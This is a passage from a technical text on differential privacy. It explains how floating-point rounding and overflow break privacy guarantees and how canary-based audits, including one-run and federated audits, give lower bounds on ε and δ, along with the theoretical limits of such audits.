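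Whole-number arithmetic can overflow. A 32-bit counter at 4,294,967,295 returns to zero when it adds one more, so a single record can move the result across the entire range. In floating-point arithmetic, the order of the records can also matter. Once a 32-bit floating-point sum reaches 16,777,216, adding 1 leaves it unchanged, however often the program repeats the step. Adding about 16.8 million ones before 8.4 million twos therefore gives twice the total of adding the twos first.

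Casacuberta and colleagues ran attacks with ε set to 0.5 or 1. In one experiment, the attack identified the dataset correctly in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. If the privacy guarantee held at ε = 0.5 and each dataset were used in half the runs, even the best attack should make about 7,500 mistakes. Versions of the attacks worked on libraries from Google and IBM, OpenDP, SmartNoise and Chorus. The datasets were contrived, but an analyst who can choose how a query system transforms each record could produce similar ones from real data.

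There are several fixes:

- When the number of records is public, the program can check beforehand that the largest possible sum fits the number format.
- It can shuffle the records randomly, so that a sensitivity bound for ordered data also covers reordering.
- It can convert decimals to whole numbers by rounding them to multiples of a fixed step, then add whole-number noise to the sum and convert back. The final conversion is post-processing, so its rounding does no harm.
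- It can add a bound on the rounding error to Δ.

Low precision is risky in training because rounding errors can build up as numbers are added. When n numbers are added in sequence, the worst-case rounding error relative to the largest number is of order n²/2^k, where k is the number of stored fraction bits. For 1,000 records, this ratio is negligible in 64-bit arithmetic (k = 52), about 0.12 in 32-bit (k = 23) and about 7,800 in bfloat16 (k = 7), a format sometimes used for neural networks. Adding the numbers in pairs, or keeping the running total in a more precise format, greatly reduces the error.

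The maintainers of all the affected libraries told Casacuberta and colleagues they were working on the problems. A replay can detect these rounding errors because it measures the sum the computer actually produces, but only if the test data trigger them.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

Privacy auditing tests the outputs instead. The auditor trains many models on a dataset D and many on a neighbour D′ that contains one extra record, called a canary. An attack then guesses which dataset produced each model. If it detects the canary at rate TPR when it is present, and raises a false alarm at rate FPR when it is absent, the earlier bound on an observer's errors can be rearranged to give

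ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

The swapped version of that bound gives a second value, and the auditor can use the larger one. TPR and FPR are estimated from a limited number of runs, so *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) replaces TPR with a lower confidence limit and FPR with an upper one. Without this correction, an attack that detected the canary once and never raised a false alarm would appear to prove that ε is infinite.

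Tramèr and colleagues used a mislabelled image of a digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner as their canary. They trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it, and guessed "present" whenever the model's loss on the image was below 2.64. This gave 4,922 correct detections and 174 false alarms, a ratio of 28. At the stated ε of 0.21, the ratio could be at most about 1.23. The confidence limits were 4,491 and 274 per 100,000, so

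ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) = 2.79.

The chance of an error in these limits was below one in ten billion. The claim of 0.21 was wrong because of the batch-size mistake described earlier. Tramèr and colleagues chose the image and the threshold using separate models, which they then discarded, to avoid picking a combination that had succeeded by luck. They estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

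Smaller errors are harder to detect. Suppose a machine assumes half its true sensitivity, so that a stated ε of 1 is actually 2.15 at δ = 0.00001. Even with the best attack on a single Gaussian release, an auditor needs roughly 10,000 runs on each dataset to have a 50% chance of refuting the stated ε at 95% confidence. A replay that includes the right record reveals the same error in two runs.

The number of runs also limits how large an ε the audit can report, as *UniAud* (2025) points out. If the attack is right every time in 1,000 runs on each dataset, the 95% lower bound on ε is only about 5.6, even if the program adds no noise.

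### Many canaries in one run

Training thousands of models is impractical for most real systems. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed independently including or excluding each of many canaries in a single run, then guessing which ones were included. If δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). An auditor who gets 90 of 100 guesses right can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least about 1.6.

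*One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) presents a version for training with a central server, where the guarantee covers a participant's whole contribution. Its canaries are extra participants who send random vectors scaled to the clipping bound. In millions of dimensions, these vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to the real updates, so many canaries can take part without interfering much.

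The auditor then computes the cosine of the angle between each canary's vector and the final model. For a canary that never took part, the cosine is close to Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the number of parameters. The auditor fits a second Gaussian to the cosines of the canaries that took part, and calculates ε from the two distributions.

Including a canary in a single noisy sum with noise multiplier 4.22 shifts its cosine with the sum by about 1/4.22 = 0.24 standard deviations, which is the μ of Gaussian differential privacy. This shift is too small to measure reliably with one canary, but averaging over 1,000 canaries measures it to within about 0.03 standard deviations. In simulations with a million dimensions and 1,000 canaries, the estimates of ε averaged 0.99 when the true value was 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14 between runs.

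Andrew and colleagues also trained a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters on data from 341,000 users, each of whom took part in one round. Adding 1,000 canaries reduced accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The table compares the theoretical ε with the estimates for two adversaries, one who sees every update from the server and one who sees only the final model.

| Noise multiplier | ε from theory | Estimate, every update | 95% lower bound, every update | Estimate, final model |
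|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 45,800 | 6.24 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 6.24 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 5.05 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The estimates are not lower bounds, since the 382 in the second row is above the theoretical limit of 300. In the last row, the attack detects less than a tenth of the theoretical limit on ε. Andrew and colleagues warn that their estimate is not a formal bound on the worst case. It assumes that canaries take part in the same way as real users, that the cosines are roughly Gaussian, and that no other attack does much better. The low estimates for the final model do not apply to local differential privacy, where the adversary reads every message.

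The method also cannot detect real records whose contributions exceed the assumed Δ because the program does not clip them properly. Each canary's vector has exactly the length of the clipping bound, so the audit tests only whether the noise is large enough for contributions of that length. To test a sensitivity estimate, the auditor has to put an extreme record through the machine's own gradient code.

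### More powerful one-run audits

In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) obtained much tighter bounds by observing the noisy gradient at every step. They scored each canary by adding up how far each noisy gradient pointed in the canary's direction. They then fit one Gaussian to the scores of the canaries that took part and another to the rest, and reported the smallest ε consistent with the uncertainty in both. This used information that earlier methods lost by turning each score into a yes-or-no guess.

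On CIFAR-10 with a theoretical ε of 8, their lower bound was about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier one-run methods. The calculation assumes that each canary's clipped gradient always has length C and that the other records' gradients do not point in its direction. They designed the canaries to meet the first condition and checked the second in experiments.

Audit results are much weaker in other settings. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) audited a different network on the same images, using several kinds of canary. At a theoretical ε of 1, it reports lower bounds close to zero for every kind, with results that varied widely from run to run. At ε = 10, two versions of its own canary design gave average lower bounds of only 0.72 and 0.98.

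Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that some of this weakness is unavoidable. They identify three situations in which a one-run audit misses a privacy loss, even with the best canaries and guesses:

- The algorithm protects most records well and a few badly. An estimate that is too small only for unusual records could escape notice this way.
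- The loss occurs only for rare outputs, which a single run will probably not produce.
- The output mixes the canaries' effects, so the auditor cannot identify one without knowing the others.

Audits with many runs do not have these built-in limits. With the right pair of datasets and the best attack, their lower bound on ε approaches the true value as the number of runs grows.

These audits all concern a single trainer or a central server. The closest result for decentralised training is Koskela and Kulkarni's calculation, whose upper and lower bounds are nearly equal. But both bounds are calculated from an assumed sensitivity, so they cannot be used to detect that it is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues' approach would suit local differential privacy, because an auditor who collects a machine's messages sees a noisy result from every round.

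### What outputs alone cannot reveal

An auditor who sees only outputs cannot always estimate ε reliably, even with better attacks. In *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2023) prove that, in the one-record local model with δ = 0, no procedure can estimate ε to a chosen precision and confidence for every algorithm, even with no limit on how many samples it draws before stopping. For example, an output might have probability one in a million for one record and one in a billion for another, which makes ε at least 6.9. That output will almost certainly not appear in a few thousand samples, and for any stopping rule, an algorithm can have outputs that are rarer still.

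Estimation is possible if the output lies in a bounded interval and its probability density changes slowly enough. Allowing δ > 0 also helps, because the auditor can ignore sufficiently rare outputs. But a realistic δ is so small that the remaining events are still hard to observe. If a bug publishes the whole dataset in one of every 1,000 runs on average, an audit of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of missing it. Yet this failure is 100 times as frequent as a stated δ of 0.00001 permits.

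In *Eureka*, Lu, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues estimate δ by training a classifier to tell apart a mechanism's outputs on two neighbouring datasets. Estimating δ to within 0.00001 took 67 million samples and about ten minutes. For values below about 10⁻⁷, they report that the method would need more storage and parallel computing than a modern supercomputer has. Their theoretical guarantee requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of output coordinates, though their experiments needed far fewer. A version that uses a neural network as the classifier is a first step towards handling longer outputs.

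A perfect test for one pair of datasets would not cover the other pairs. With 100 yes-or-no records, there are about 10³⁰ possible datasets, and an algorithm could be private on all but one of them. Lu and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure can estimate δ reliably for every such algorithm from its outputs. They therefore consider only a chosen list of datasets and the neighbours formed by removing one record. A machine with 1,000 records then has 1,000 neighbouring datasets to test, but none contains a record more extreme than those the machine already holds.
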